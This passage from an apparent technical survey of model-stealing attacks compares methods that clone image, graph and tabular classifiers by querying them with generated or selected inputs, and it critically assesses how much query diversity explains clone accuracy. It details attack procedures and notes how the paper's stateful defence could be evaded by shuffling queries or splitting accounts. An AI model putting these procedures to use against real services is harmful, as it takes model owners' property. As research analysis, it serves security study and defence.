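An attacker who knows the class names can have a language model write many different prompts for each class. *StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng et al., 2025) does this with GPT-4o mini. Every prompt follows a template that specifies the subject, background, angle or pose, lighting, and style. The attacker generates one image per prompt and sends 10,000 of these images to the victim.

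The victims are large pre-trained networks that the owner has adapted to a new task with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The attacker adapts a pre-trained network the same way, starting from either the victim's original network or a different one. The table gives the clone's accuracy on 200 bird species and 67 kinds of indoor scene.

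| Source of the prompts | Birds, same network | Scenes, same network | Birds, different network | Scenes, different network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the template | 76.3% | 83.1% | 49.2% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o mini with the template | 75.4% | 82.4% | 45.7% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o mini without the template | 72.3% | 80.9% | 42.2% | 54.5% |
| No language model | 70.7% | 74.7% | 39.2% | 47.1% |

Removing the language model lowers the clone's score by 4.7 to 12.1 points. The drop is larger when the attacker starts from a different network, probably because the clone then has more to learn from the queries. This is close to a direct test of prompt variety, but the language model also adds detail that may make each image more accurate. Repeating one detailed prompt per class would have separated the two effects. Real photographs remain competitive on some tasks. On 101 kinds of food, when the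 attacker started from the same network, Knockoff Nets reached 82.5% with real photographs and the language-model prompts reached 79.0%.

### Stealix: prompts that evolve

Stealix needs neither class names nor a person to write prompts. The attacker has one real image per class, called the seed, and sees only hard labels. Because of the seeds, the attack is not strictly data-free. For each class, the attacker keeps a population of ten triplets. A triplet consists of the seed, a generated image that the victim put in the target class (an accepted image), and one that it put elsewhere (a rejected image). At the start there are no generated images, so the triplets contain only the seed. Each generation then has three stages:

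1. **Fit a prompt to each triplet.** A vision-language model converts images and text into vectors in a shared space. Starting from a random prompt of 16 tokens, the attacker adjusts the tokens over 500 steps to bring the prompt's vector closer to those of the seed and the accepted image and further from that of the rejected image. This uses no queries.
2. **Score the prompt.** Stable Diffusion makes ten images from it, and the attacker sends them to the victim. The fitness, called prompt consistency, is the share that the victim puts in the target class.
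3. **Make new triplets.** The fittest triplet survives unchanged. To choose each of five parents, the attacker draws five triplets at random and keeps the fittest, a procedure called tournament selection. Pairs of parents exchange images to form new triplets, and each image then has a 60% chance of being swapped for a random one of the same type.

For an image x with vector I(x) and a prompt p with vector T(p), the loss in the first stage is 1 − cos(I(x), T(p)) if the victim puts x in the target class and max(0, cos(I(x), T(p))) otherwise. The attacker sums this loss over the triplet. When the search ends, the clone trains on the seeds and every generated image, accepted or rejected.

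The fitted prompts are mostly gibberish. One seed image for the class "person" also showed a large dog, and the first prompt included the words "beagle" and "collie", produced images of dogs, and had a consistency of 0. With one of those images as the rejected image, the next prompt had no dog-related words and a consistency of 1.

#### Where the variety comes from

Prompt consistency does not measure variety, since ten near-copies of one accepted image score 1, the same as ten very different accepted images. Variety comes from exchanging and replacing images, because a different triplet leads to a different prompt. When each class has only one seed image, replacing the seed has no effect, so only the other two images can vary. The chance that at least one of them is replaced is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. The random starting prompt and the generator's noise also add variety.

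The search is short because a budget of 500 queries per class allows only 50 prompts, in five generations of ten, so the attacker makes new triplets only four times. The scores are also noisy. A prompt whose images the victim accepts 70% of the time will score from 0.5 to 0.9 in about 92% of trials. This noise probably helps preserve variety, since mediocre triplets often survive selection.

#### Accuracy

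Zhuang and colleagues tested the attack on four datasets. PASCAL VOC contains photographs labelled by their largest object, and DomainNet contains ten kinds of object in six styles, including sketches and clip art. The victim was a ResNet-34 and the clone a ResNet-18. Each attack had 500 queries per class, except DFME, which had 2 million.

| Source of the queries | EuroSAT | PASCAL VOC | CIFAR-10 | DomainNet |
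|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealix | 65.9% | 40.0% | 49.6% | 48.4% |
| Stealix without evolution | 60.1% | 26.7% | 33.8% | 39.2% |
| DA-Fusion | 59.0% | 16.4% | 26.7% | 28.4% |
| Real Guidance | 51.2% | 24.0% | 27.4% | 31.9% |
| ASPKD | 39.2% | 25.7% | 27.1% | 27.3% |
| Knockoff Nets | 40.1% | 22.3% | 24.4% | 39.3% |
| DFME | 11.1% | 6.6% | 23.7% | 18.5% |
| The victim's own training images | 95.6% | 34.6% | 76.7% | 74.6% |
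| Accuracy of the victim itself | 98.2% | 82.7% | 93.8% | 83.9% |

DA-Fusion learns a numerical prompt from the seed image, without feedback from the victim. Stealix beats the best competing attack by between 6.9 points (on EuroSAT) and 22.2 points (on CIFAR-10). The gain on CIFAR-10 is large even though its class names are ordinary words that the generator can depict, so the fixed prompts there are more likely to be narrow than wrong. On PASCAL VOC, Stealix even beats querying with the victim's own training images, but there are only about 73 of those per class.

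Zhuang and colleagues also plotted accuracy and consistency at smaller budgets. On PASCAL VOC and DomainNet, Real Guidance started with higher consistency, but Stealix overtook it as the budget grew.

The clones are weak in absolute terms, partly because the experimenters trained them with the victim's settings instead of tuning them. Comparing these figures with those in other papers is therefore risky. Shi and colleagues got 47.9% on CIFAR-10 from a fixed prompt, 5,000 hard labels and no pre-training, whereas Real Guidance gets 27.4% here from nearly the same prompt and the same number of labels. The gap of about 20 points is almost as large as Stealix's best gain. ASPKD also did much better in its own paper, reaching 53.5% agreement at 512 queries per class, but there it used soft labels and a clone pre-trained on other photographs.

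The attack also worked on a public model that detects sexual images, whose training data are not public. With 500 queries for each of the two classes, Stealix reached 73.0% accuracy on a test set of only 200 images, compared with 92.0% for the victim. Real Guidance could not produce the explicit images and stayed at 50.0%, the same as guessing.

#### Testing the role of evolution

Without evolution, the attacker fits prompts to the seed alone. On EuroSAT, this already beats every competing attack, and evolution adds 5.8 points. Most of the advantage over prompting with class names on this dataset comes from describing a real satellite image. On the other three datasets, evolution adds 9.2 to 15.8 points. This test removes both the victim's feedback and the recombination of images, so it cannot show whether evolution improves the images by making them more relevant or more varied.

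Consistency seems useful as a fitness measure. As it rose, the distance between the average feature vectors of the generated images and the victim's training images fell, with rank correlations between −0.63 and −0.88. But comparing averages ignores spread, so a prompt that produced the same typical image every time would do well on this test. Zhuang and colleagues also trained clones on equal numbers of accepted images from a low-scoring and a high-scoring prompt, and the high-scoring prompt gave the better clone on all four datasets.

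They measured diversity directly with recall, which estimates how much of the real data the generated images cover. Each generated image is the centre of a sphere in feature space that extends to one of its nearest generated neighbours. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one sphere.

| Attack | EuroSAT | PASCAL VOC | CIFAR-10 | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealix | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
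| DA-Fusion | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Real Guidance | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

Real Guidance and Stealix had similar consistency on every dataset except EuroSAT, so the Stealix paper attributes Stealix's higher accuracy on the other three datasets to its greater diversity. Recall is a better measure of diversity here than class entropy because it measures closeness to real images, which the coverage argument requires. However, a generated image far from all the others gets a large sphere, which can cover real images it does not resemble. Stealix's failed prompts could produce such outliers and raise its recall.

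### DiMEx: searching behind the prompt

*DiMEx* (January 2026) searches over the generator's latent vectors instead of its prompts. A latent vector is a compressed representation of an image, and in Stable Diffusion 1.5 it has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers. That is too many to search by trial and error, so the attacker searches for a much shorter vector θ and converts it to a latent vector z = Aθ, where A is a fixed random matrix.

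The attacker guides the search with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value and its uncertainty at untested points. Here, it predicts the entropy of the victim's output, which is highest when the victim assigns equal probability to every class. In each round, the attacker uses the Gaussian process to pick a promising θ, adds small random changes to z to make a cloud of similar latent vectors, and sends the resulting images to the victim. The attacker then updates the Gaussian process with the entropy at the centre of the cloud. After the last round, the attacker trains the clone on all the images.

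Like BAM's fitness, this objective scores each image separately and does not reward variety. Exploring uncertain regions can spread the centres out, but each cloud consists of near-copies, meant to help train the clone on how the victim's output changes around a point. With clouds of 20, for example, 2,000 queries would cover only 100 centres.

The table shows agreement with a ResNet-34 victim when the attacker sees only hard labels. The competing attacks are Knockoff Nets, DFME and BESA. BESA is designed to recover clean features when a defender has altered the victim's outputs. STL-10 has ten classes of larger photographs.

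| Dataset | DiMEx, 2,000 queries | Best competitor, 2,000 queries | DiMEx, 100,000 queries | Best competitor, 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 52.1% | 45.2% | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.5% | 35.4% | 83.1% | 85.2% |
| GTSRB | 55.4% | 44.5% | 96.1% | 97.2% |
| STL-10 | 45.2% | 41.5% | 80.8% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.0% | 15.0% | 59.4% | 55.0% |

DiMEx leads on all five datasets at both 2,000 and 10,000 queries. By 100,000, at least one competing method has overtaken it on every dataset except CIFAR-100. Realistic images let the attacker avoid a slow start, but the advantage fades as competing methods learn from more queries.

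The entropy of a hard label is always 0, so the search would get the same score everywhere, and the paper does not explain what replaces entropy in the hard-label tests. The early lead may therefore come entirely from the generator's realistic images. The reported result for DFME, 85.2% agreement on CIFAR-10 after 100,000 hard-label queries, is hard to believe. Truong and colleagues needed about 10 million soft-label queries to reach 85% accuracy, and Zhuang and colleagues got only 23.7% accuracy from DFME with 20 million hard-label queries.

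#### The proposed defence

*DiMEx* also presents a defence, the Hybrid Stateful Ensemble, which makes two checks. The first compares the victim's answer with those of several small models trained on parts of its data, and flags the query if too few match. The second checks whether a client's recent queries move in a steady direction. It computes the steps vₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁, where hₜ is the victim's features for query t, and averages the cosine between consecutive steps. A high average suggests that the client is moving towards a target.

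| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Attack success rate | Loss of accuracy for honest users (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | – |
| PRADA's distance test | 61.2% | 2.1 |
| Agreement check only | 55.4% | 0.8 |
| Direction check only | 41.2% | 0.5 |
| Both checks | 21.6% | 1.4 |

The two checks add about 2 milliseconds to each query, compared with about 33 for PRADA. But the paper does not define the attack success rate, and the reasoning behind the direction check is doubtful. The check assumes that the cosine between successive steps averages near 0 in ordinary traffic. If queries are independent, the average is closer to −0.5, because a step towards an unusual image is usually followed by a step back. The images within one of DiMEx's clouds vary independently around a centre, so they should look much like ordinary traffic on this measure. An attacker could disguise any remaining trend by shuffling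 the queries within each round or splitting them between accounts, and the paper tests neither.

### When the generator lacks the victim's subject

Prompts and latent searches can only select from what the generator is able to produce. Hondru and Ionescu saw this limit with facial expressions, where their generated faces had a Fréchet distance of 173.5 from the real ones, compared with 30.6 for their food images (lower is closer).

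Zhuang and colleagues tested two medical datasets, one of tissue samples with and without tumours and one of retina photographs sorted into five grades of disease. Stable Diffusion struggled to produce images that resembled retinas. On the tissue samples, with 500 queries per class, Stealix reached 62.2%, only 0.4 points more than Real Guidance, while the victim model reached 91.2%. Using the victim's own training images as queries gave 76.3%, so much of the shortfall comes from the generated images.

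On the retina photographs, Stealix reached 58.0%. Real Guidance reached 56.1%, the same as querying with CIFAR-10 pictures of animals and vehicles. Querying with the victim's own training images gave only 59.4%, so there is little room on this dataset for any attack to do much better than the others.

Feedback from the victim cannot fully make up for a poor generator. A classifier has to put every image in one of its classes, so a prompt can reach high consistency with images that look nothing like the real ones. For example, a classifier labelled Black-Box Ripper's altered cat a squirrel monkey. An attacker with one seed per class also has few real images to check the results against. *DiMEx* cites medical and industrial imaging as reasons for an attack without proxy data, but its five test datasets contain only digits, traffic signs and everyday objects, all of which Stable Diffusion can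 draw.

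## Choosing a varied subset from many candidates

An attacker can also get variety by generating far more inputs than the query budget allows and sending the victim only a spread-out subset. The extra candidates don't use up the budget, because the attacker can run them through the clone model without querying the victim. CaBaGE works this way, but it chooses images by class and by how much the clones disagree, while other attacks choose by distance.

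### Two ways to spread out a selection

In k-center selection, the attacker tries to leave no candidate far from a chosen one. For a pool P, the aim is to find a set S of the allowed size that minimises

max over x in P of min over s in S of ‖x − s‖.

One way to choose a varied subset is to minimize the largest distance from any candidate to its nearest chosen query. This is the distance d from the coverage bound, measured from the candidates instead of from real inputs. Finding the best subset is impractical for a large pool, so attackers use a greedy method that starts with one candidate and repeatedly adds the one farthest from everything chosen so far. The resulting largest distance is at most twice the smallest possible for a subset of the same size.

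The other common method is k-means clustering. It divides the pool into as many groups as the attacker has queries to send, with the aim of minimizing the total squared distance between candidates and the mean of their group. The attacker then sends the candidate nearest to each mean.

Suppose the budget is three and the candidates are six points in the plane: A (0, 0), B (1, 0), C (2, 0), D (6, 0), E (7, 0) and F (3, 5). The table shows greedy k-center selection starting from A.

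| Candidate | Distance to A | Distance to the nearest of A and E | Distance to the nearest of A, E and F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 5.83 | 5.83 | 0 |

The attacker adds E because it is farthest from A, and then adds F. This leaves C at a distance of 2 from the nearest chosen point. With k-means, the groups are {A, B, C}, {D, E} and {F}, and the attacker sends B, F and either D or E. Every candidate is then within 1 of a chosen point, which is the best possible result. Only 6 of the 20 possible random selections include one point from each group.

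Both methods choose F. This is a good use of a query if F is a rare but realistic input, but it wastes a third of the budget if F is a failed image. In a large pool, k-means is less likely to waste a query this way. A single outlier can determine the largest distance, so k-center selection picks it immediately, but the outlier adds only one term to the sum that k-means minimises.

### ActiveThief: k-center selection from public photographs

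*ACTIVETHIEF* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) selected queries from 100,000 unlabelled ImageNet photographs. ActiveThief and Marich, the attack described next, both select from public data, so they are relevant to synthetic query sets only by analogy.

ActiveThief starts with random photographs, which use a tenth of the budget. In each of ten rounds, the attacker trains a new clone on the victim's hard labels so far, runs the remaining photographs through it, and uses its predictions to choose the next batch. The paper compares random choice with four strategies:

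- **Uncertainty** takes the photographs for which the clone's prediction has the highest entropy.
- **K-center** uses the distances between the clone's predicted probabilities.
- **Boundary** takes the photographs that need the smallest change to alter the clone's top class. The attacker sends the unaltered photographs.
- **Combined** first keeps the photographs closest to the boundary, as many as the total budget, and then chooses each batch from them by k-center selection.

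The combined strategy addresses a weakness in each of its parts. K-center selection can pick photographs that do little to improve the clone, and the boundary strategy can pick many nearly identical ones.

The table gives agreement with the victim model on two of the three image datasets.

| Strategy | CIFAR-10, 10,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 20,000 | CIFAR-10, 30,000 | GTSRB, 10,000 queries | GTSRB, 20,000 | GTSRB, 30,000 |
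|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.8% | 71.4% | 76.8% | 67.7% | 79.5% | 83.8% |
| Uncertainty | 63.4% | 73.0% | 76.8% | 67.3% | 80.1% | 85.5% |
| K-center | 64.2% | 73.0% | 78.3% | 70.9% | 83.6% | 85.9% |
| Boundary | 62.5% | 71.5% | 77.0% | 72.7% | 83.4% | 84.0% |
| Combined | 61.5% | 73.5% | 78.4% | 70.8% | 84.3% | 86.7% |

Across three image datasets and five budgets, k-center selection beat random choice in 14 of 15 tests, by 1.8 points on average. The combined strategy came first in eight tests and k-center alone in five. On all three datasets, the combined strategy did worse than k-center at 10,000 queries but better at 30,000, probably because a better-trained clone gives a more useful boundary. At the smaller budget, the first step also keeps only 10,000 photographs, which leaves less variety to choose from. Many of these differences are under one point, and the paper gives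 no margins of error.

The number of queries and the type of label mattered more than the method of selecting the subset. On CIFAR-10, 5,000 extra random queries raised agreement from 63.8% to 68.9%, and soft labels raised agreement with k-center selection at 10,000 queries from 64.2% to 77.3%.

Measuring distance between predictions also limits the variety that k-center selection can find. Two very different photographs that the clone confidently classifies as cats are at distance 0. Once the attacker has one confident photograph of each of ten classes, a photograph whose prediction is spread evenly over all ten is 0.95 from the nearest of them, while one split evenly between two classes is 0.71 away. K-center selection therefore picks the most ambiguous photograph next, much as the uncertainty strategy does.

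A selection method cannot add variety that the pool lacks. Pal and colleagues found consistently lower agreement when the pool was CIFAR-10 photographs, which they describe as less diverse than ImageNet. With 100,000 noise images, agreement was 10.6% for the CIFAR-10 victim, about the same as guessing. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) report in *Supplementary material for ACTIVETHIEF* that this victim labelled 98.4% of noise images as frogs and almost none as seven of the other classes. An attacker selecting from that pool would find hardly any images for those seven classes.

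### Marich: entropy, clusters and mismatch

Karmakar and Basu designed Marich for smaller budgets of hard-label queries. In each round, the attacker applies three filters to the pool:

1. **Entropy.** Keep a batch of candidates for which the clone's prediction has the highest entropy.
2. **Clusters.** For each of these, compute the gradient of that entropy, which shows how changing the input would change the clone's uncertainty. Group the gradients by k-means, with one cluster per class, and keep the 80% of candidates closest to the cluster centres.
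3. **Mismatch.** Find the earlier queries on which the clone differs most from the victim, and send the 80% of remaining candidates that lie closest to them.

A batch of 250 candidates therefore shrinks to 200 and then to 160 queries. Karmakar and Basu cluster the candidates before applying the mismatch filter because the filter alone might take all its queries from one region.

The formula for the second filter may not produce the intended variety. It sums a candidate's squared distances to all the centres, which is smallest at the average of the centres. With centres at −1 and 1, a candidate at 0 scores 2 and a candidate at either centre scores 4, so the candidate at 0 is chosen first. Selecting candidates close to their own cluster's centre would avoid this.

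The table compares the clones' accuracy with that of clones trained on k-center and random selections of the same size. BERT is a language model, used here to classify news articles.

| Victim (accuracy) | Clone | Candidates | Queries | Marich | K-center | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression (90.8%) | Logistic regression | Handwritten letters | 1,863 | 74.0% | 47.6% | 46.9% |
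| Digits, logistic regression (90.8%) | Logistic regression | CIFAR-10 photographs | 959 | 81.1% | 56.3% | 69.2% |
| Digits, convolutional network (94.8%) | Convolutional network | Handwritten letters | 6,317 | 86.8% | 84.9% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet (91.8%) | Convolutional network | ImageNet photographs | 8,429 | 56.1% | 37.2% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet (91.8%) | Pre-trained ResNet-18 | ImageNet photographs | 8,429 | 71.7% | 70.7% | 70.5% |
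| News articles, BERT (98.6%) | BERT | Other news articles | 474 | 85.5% | 70.5% | 76.3% |

The paper is inconsistent about some of these figures. It also gives 86.8% for Marich for the second row, 1,863 queries for the third, and 87.0% with 1,070 queries for the last.

Marich came first in all six comparisons, but its lead was only about one point when the clone was pre-trained on other photographs. None of the experiments ran Marich without the cluster filter, so they cannot show how much of its lead came from variety. Choosing by entropy alone gave 49.4% in the first row and 79.1% in the second, so the other two filters together added about 25 and 2 points respectively.

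K-center selection did worse than random choice in three of the six comparisons. The difference in the last row could be due to chance, because accuracy there varied by about 16 points between runs, but the 13-point gap in the second row is too large to be due to chance.

### K-means selection on graphs

An experiment by Podhajski and colleagues suggests why k-center selection can fail. Their attacker has a pool of real graph nodes and converts each one into features with a network that never saw the victim's answers. The network has random parameters on some datasets and is trained on the unlabelled pool on others. The attacker then divides the nodes into as many clusters as there are queries, sends the victim the node nearest to each cluster's centre, and trains a small classifier on the hard labels.

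With 100 queries, k-means selection beat random choice on all five datasets, by 1.8 to 5.6 points of accuracy. The advantage grew as the number of queries fell, which fits the class-coverage results above. With ten queries to a different type of victim model, k-means selection raised the clone's accuracy from 54.7% to 64.3% on Cora, a network of research papers linked by citations.

They also tried other selection rules. Herding picks nodes so that their average stays close to that of the whole pool. Margin sampling picks nodes for which the clone's top two probabilities are close. The table below gives accuracy on two networks of researchers. The random and k-means results come from the main comparison at 100 queries.

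| Selection rule | Physics | Computer science |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | 91.2% | 78.4% |
| Herding | 88.4% | 76.1% |
| Random | 86.0% | 74.2% |
| Margin | 82.7% | 75.4% |
| K-center | 77.3% | 54.5% |
| Entropy | 56.4% | 57.9% |

K-means and k-center selection both spread the queries out, but k-means came first, while k-center fell 9 to 20 points below random choice. This is probably because k-means picks typical nodes from each part of the pool, while k-center picks nodes at the pool's edges. When the attacker has only 100 queries, unusual nodes use up queries needed for common ones.

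*CEGA* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) protects against this by ranking nodes higher if they are central in the graph, if the clone is uncertain about them, and if they are unlike those already queried. To assess the last criterion, it clusters the earlier queries and checks whether a candidate falls into an over-represented cluster.

### When the attacker makes the candidates

*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies farthest-point selection to synthetic inputs. The victims classify rows of a table, and the attacker starts with as little as one real row per class. The attack makes candidates by combining the values of two rows or changing some values of one. Farthest-point selection on its own would choose extreme outliers, so the attack first discards every candidate whose distance to the nearest real row exceeds the 90th percentile of nearest-neighbour distances among the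 real rows. It then repeatedly takes the candidate farthest from the current pool.

CUTPURSE improved agreement by 7.0 points over an earlier attack that used the explanations some services return with their predictions. That gain is for the whole attack, which also searches for decision boundaries and chooses feature values from a grid.

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stealing Attack against Graph Classification with Authenticity, Uncertainty and Diversity*, also synthesised their queries. Their victims classify whole graphs, such as molecules, and return hard labels. The attacker has 10% of the real graphs, or 1% for the largest dataset, and makes one altered copy of each in every round. It sends all the copies, so the variety comes from how it makes them and not from selecting among a surplus. The paper compares three versions:

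- **MSA-AU** adds or removes a few edges to make the clone less certain.
- **MSA-AD** swaps a small part of the graph with part of another randomly chosen graph, and never uses the same pair twice.
- **MSA-AUD** makes the swap first and then changes the edges.

The table shows agreement after 20 rounds, averaged over three types of victim network. The third column is for a clone trained only on the original graphs.

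| Dataset | Classes | Originals only | MSA-AU | MSA-AD | MSA-AUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES | 6 | 46.6% | 62.8% | 68.7% | 72.9% |
| COIL-DEL | 100 | 22.0% | 59.8% | 66.9% | 69.8% |
| NCI1 | 2 | 85.7% | 94.1% | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| TRIANGLES | 10 | 43.1% | 68.3% | 68.0% | 70.7% |

Adding the swaps raised agreement by about 10 points on the first two datasets and by 1 to 2 points on the others. Zhu and colleagues also tracked agreement by round on COIL-DEL, where MSA-AU and MSA-AUD were close in the early rounds before MSA-AUD moved steadily ahead.

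Their explanation is that MSA-AU begins to repeat itself. Once the clone has nearly stopped changing, the same original graph leads to nearly the same altered copy in round 20 as in round 19. They checked this by comparing the victim's outputs for the two rounds. The differences were mostly near zero for MSA-AU and much larger for the versions with swaps. However, variety may not explain the entire gain, because swapping also changes node features and MSA-AU does not.

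### Budget and redundancy

The advantage of k-means selection shrank as the budget grew, while that of MSA-AUD increased. Both can happen in a simple model where the pool consists of 1,000 equally large groups of near-identical candidates. A perfectly spread-out selection picks from a new group with every query until it has covered them all, while q random queries cover an expected fraction 1 − 0.999^q of the groups.

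| Queries | Groups reached by spreading out | Groups reached at random |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 99.3% |

Spreading queries across groups of similar candidates improves most on random selection when the query budget is about equal to the number of groups. With a much smaller budget, random selection rarely picks from the same group twice, and with a much larger one it covers nearly every group. If some groups are much smaller than others, random selection needs more queries to reach them, so spreading queries out still helps at larger budgets.

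The graph nodes probably form few groups compared with the budgets tested, so random selection quickly catches up with selection for variety. ActiveThief's pool of ImageNet photographs contains few near-copies, which would explain why k-center selection gained less than two points on average. In MSA-AU, late rounds add queries but hardly any new kinds of graph, so the benefit of avoiding repetition grows with the budget.

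Images from a partly collapsed generator would be more redundant than public photographs, so selection should help more with such a generator than it did in ActiveThief. But generators also produce failed images, which k-center selection would tend to pick first. An attacker could reduce that risk by using k-means or by removing unrealistic candidates beforehand, as CUTPURSE does.

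## How closely diversity tracks the accuracy of the copy

Liu, Wen and colleagues make the strongest claim for diversity. They title one section of their paper "Diversity is All You Need" and call class entropy the key influence on the clone, whether the attacker queries with photographs or generated images. Their main evidence is a comparison of six clones of one CIFAR-10 victim, each trained on a different query set.

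### Six query sets and one correlation

The victim was a ResNet-34 with 93.0% accuracy, and all six clones were ResNet-18s.

| Query set | Class entropy (nats) | Clone's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA images | 1.05 | 18.4% |
| SVHN images | 1.10 | 36.9% |
| Random noise | 1.20 | 32.8% |
| Images from their own generator | 1.95 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.16 | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10 images | 2.30 | 92.5% |

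The Pearson correlation between entropy and accuracy is 0.98, where 1 would mean the points lie on a rising straight line. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values, is 0.94, with only SVHN and noise out of order.

Both correlations are high, but they come from six points in two clusters, with nothing between 1.20 and 1.95 nats. Replacing every entropy in the lower cluster with 0 and every entropy in the upper cluster with 1 also gives a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy. The table shows that three query sets worked and three did not, but it can't show whether a little more entropy brings a little more accuracy. Within the clusters, entropy tracks accuracy only loosely. SVHN has only 0.05 nats more than CelebA, but its clone is twice as accurate. CIFAR-100 has 0.21 nats more than the generator's images, but its clone is only 0.3 percentage points more accurate.

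Any other property that separates the two clusters would correlate with accuracy about as well. Similarity to the victim's training data nearly separates them. CIFAR-10 is the victim's own dataset and CIFAR-100 contains the same kind of small photographs, while faces, house numbers and noise are all very different. The exception is the generator's images, which look nothing like CIFAR-10. Liu, Wen and colleagues take this as evidence that entropy matters more than similarity. But the images could still resemble the training data in ways that affect a classifier's output and that a person wouldn't notice, as the t-SNE plots in their paper weakly suggest.

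The number of queries may also differ. The results for noise and the generator match those from the experiments with 20 million queries, whereas CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. The paper does not state how many queries the attacker sent from each photograph collection.

The paper notes that DFME is an exception. DFME's images have comparatively low entropy, but its clone reached 86.9% accuracy, only 1.6 points below the clone from the paper's own method. The paper suggests that this is because the victim's answers to difficult images are especially informative, and it concedes that diversity is not the only factor. Its conclusion calls diversity "one of the key points".

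They also varied the size of their generator and the number of its convolutional blocks, and found that entropy and accuracy rose together. This is better evidence than the six query sets provide, because the victim, the clone and the training method stayed the same. But a better generator may also produce images that are more realistic, or more varied within each class.

At least six factors could explain differences between clones: class balance, variety within each class, closeness to the real data, closeness to the decision boundaries, the number of queries, and how the attacker trains the clone. No study has varied all six separately, but several have varied one or two.

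### Class balance

In the most direct test of class balance, by Sanyal and colleagues, the class-entropy term raised the accuracy of DFMS-HL's clone by about 6 points, or a tenth of the 60-point gap between the two clusters above.

With soft labels, the attacker may not need images of every class. *Thief, Beware of What Get You There* (2021) describes an experiment in which the attacker queried a Fashion-MNIST victim with the victim's own training images, leaving out one or more classes. The clone still classified the missing classes with high precision. Soft labels make this possible because a shirt that gets a probability of 0.10 for "coat" and another that gets 0.01 together carry some information about coats. Querying the same victim with MNIST digits gave a clone with 66.7% accuracy on clothing. Both results would probably be much worse with hard labels.

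Class balance also cannot explain differences between query sets that are equally balanced. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber queried a CIFAR-10 victim with random samples of CIFAR-10 photographs and recorded only hard labels. The classes are equally common, so samples of 1,000 and 45,000 photographs have almost the same class entropy, about 2.30 nats. But a small network trained from scratch reached 50.4% accuracy with 1,000 photographs and 90.5% with 45,000.

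### Variety within a class, and the number of queries

The additional 44,000 photographs gave the clone more examples and also covered more of the ways cats or lorries can differ. Random sampling changes both the number of queries and their variety at once. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to keep the number of queries fixed and change only how spread out they are.

The experiments that come closest to isolating the effect of diversity found modest gains. Swapping parts between graphs raised agreement by 1 to 10 points. K-means selection of graph nodes raised accuracy by 1.8 to 5.6 points, though some of that gain may come from reaching more classes. K-center selection of photographs raised agreement by 1.8 points on average. In their SCME attack, Liu, Zhang and colleagues aimed for class balance, differences within classes and closeness to the decision boundary together, so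 its overall results cannot show which of the three helped.

These gains are small compared with the 40 points from a larger random sample, but that sample grew 45-fold, and the selection experiments started from pools that were already varied. An attacker with a repetitive generator might gain more from greater variety.

### Closeness to the real data

Shafran and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from queries outside the victim's data distribution. The attacker started with a random share of the victim's training images, from none to half, and filled the rest of the query budget with noise, SVHN photographs or CIFAR-100 photographs. The total number of queries equaled the size of the training set, except with DFME's generated images, where the attacker could send 20 million.

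The table shows the clone's accuracy for some of these mixtures. The victim was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.5% accuracy.

| Share of the training images | Other queries | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Noise | 26.4% | 47.2% |
| 1% | SVHN | 68.1% | 75.3% |
| 10% | Noise | 81.3% | 82.6% |

A clone made by querying only 10% of the training images reached 79.2% with soft labels, so tens of thousands of noise queries added only 3.4 points. The clone reached 92.1% when the attacker queried only half of the training images.

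Class entropy is unlikely to be the main explanation for the first two rows. In the table by Liu, Wen and colleagues, noise has slightly higher entropy than SVHN on a victim with the same architecture. Here, SVHN beats noise by 28 points with soft labels and 42 with hard labels. SVHN's house numbers are photographs, with edges, shadows and smooth surfaces like those in CIFAR-10, so closeness to the real data is a more likely explanation. However, the two victims were trained separately, and Shafran and colleagues did not measure entropy.

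#### How far the altered victims support the conclusion

Shafran and colleagues altered victim models to give false answers whenever their confidence was below a threshold, which affected real images as well as outside queries. At a 95% threshold, the victim gave false answers to 40.5% of real test images, and its own accuracy fell from 95.5% to 60.4%. At 75%, it gave false answers to 7.4% of them, and its accuracy was 91.4%. Some of the attacker's loss at the higher thresholds may therefore come from wrong labels on real images. Shafran and colleagues present the alteration as a way to test their hypothesis, not as a defence.

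Their estimate that one random query in ten million falls in the realistic set is also less reliable than it sounds, because it depends mainly on the victim's confidence setting rather than on how realistic the images are. They counted a noise image as realistic if the victim classified it with more than 90% confidence, using a setting that makes all predictions less confident. Without that setting, 59% of noise images passed the same test.

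#### The victim as a labelling service

Soft labels, hard labels and the true labels gave nearly the same accuracy when the attacker used only real training images, and the clone learned at a similar speed from all three. The victim was then only supplying labels, which the attacker could have paid people to provide instead. Shafran and colleagues estimate that labelling the 60,000 CIFAR-10 images through Amazon's service would cost $2,400. DFME's 20 million queries would cost less than that only if the price were below 12 cents per thousand, which is far below the commercial prices given earlier. An attacker with 3,000 real images could pay up to 80 cents per query for the same total.

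#### Real photographs and generated images compared

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber also compared CIFAR-10 photographs with images of the same ten classes from CINIC-10, a larger and more difficult photograph collection, and from Stable Diffusion. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 clone pretrained on ImageNet. The victim was a ResNet-34 with 93.6% accuracy that returned hard labels.

| Queries | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Stable Diffusion |
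|---|---|---|---|
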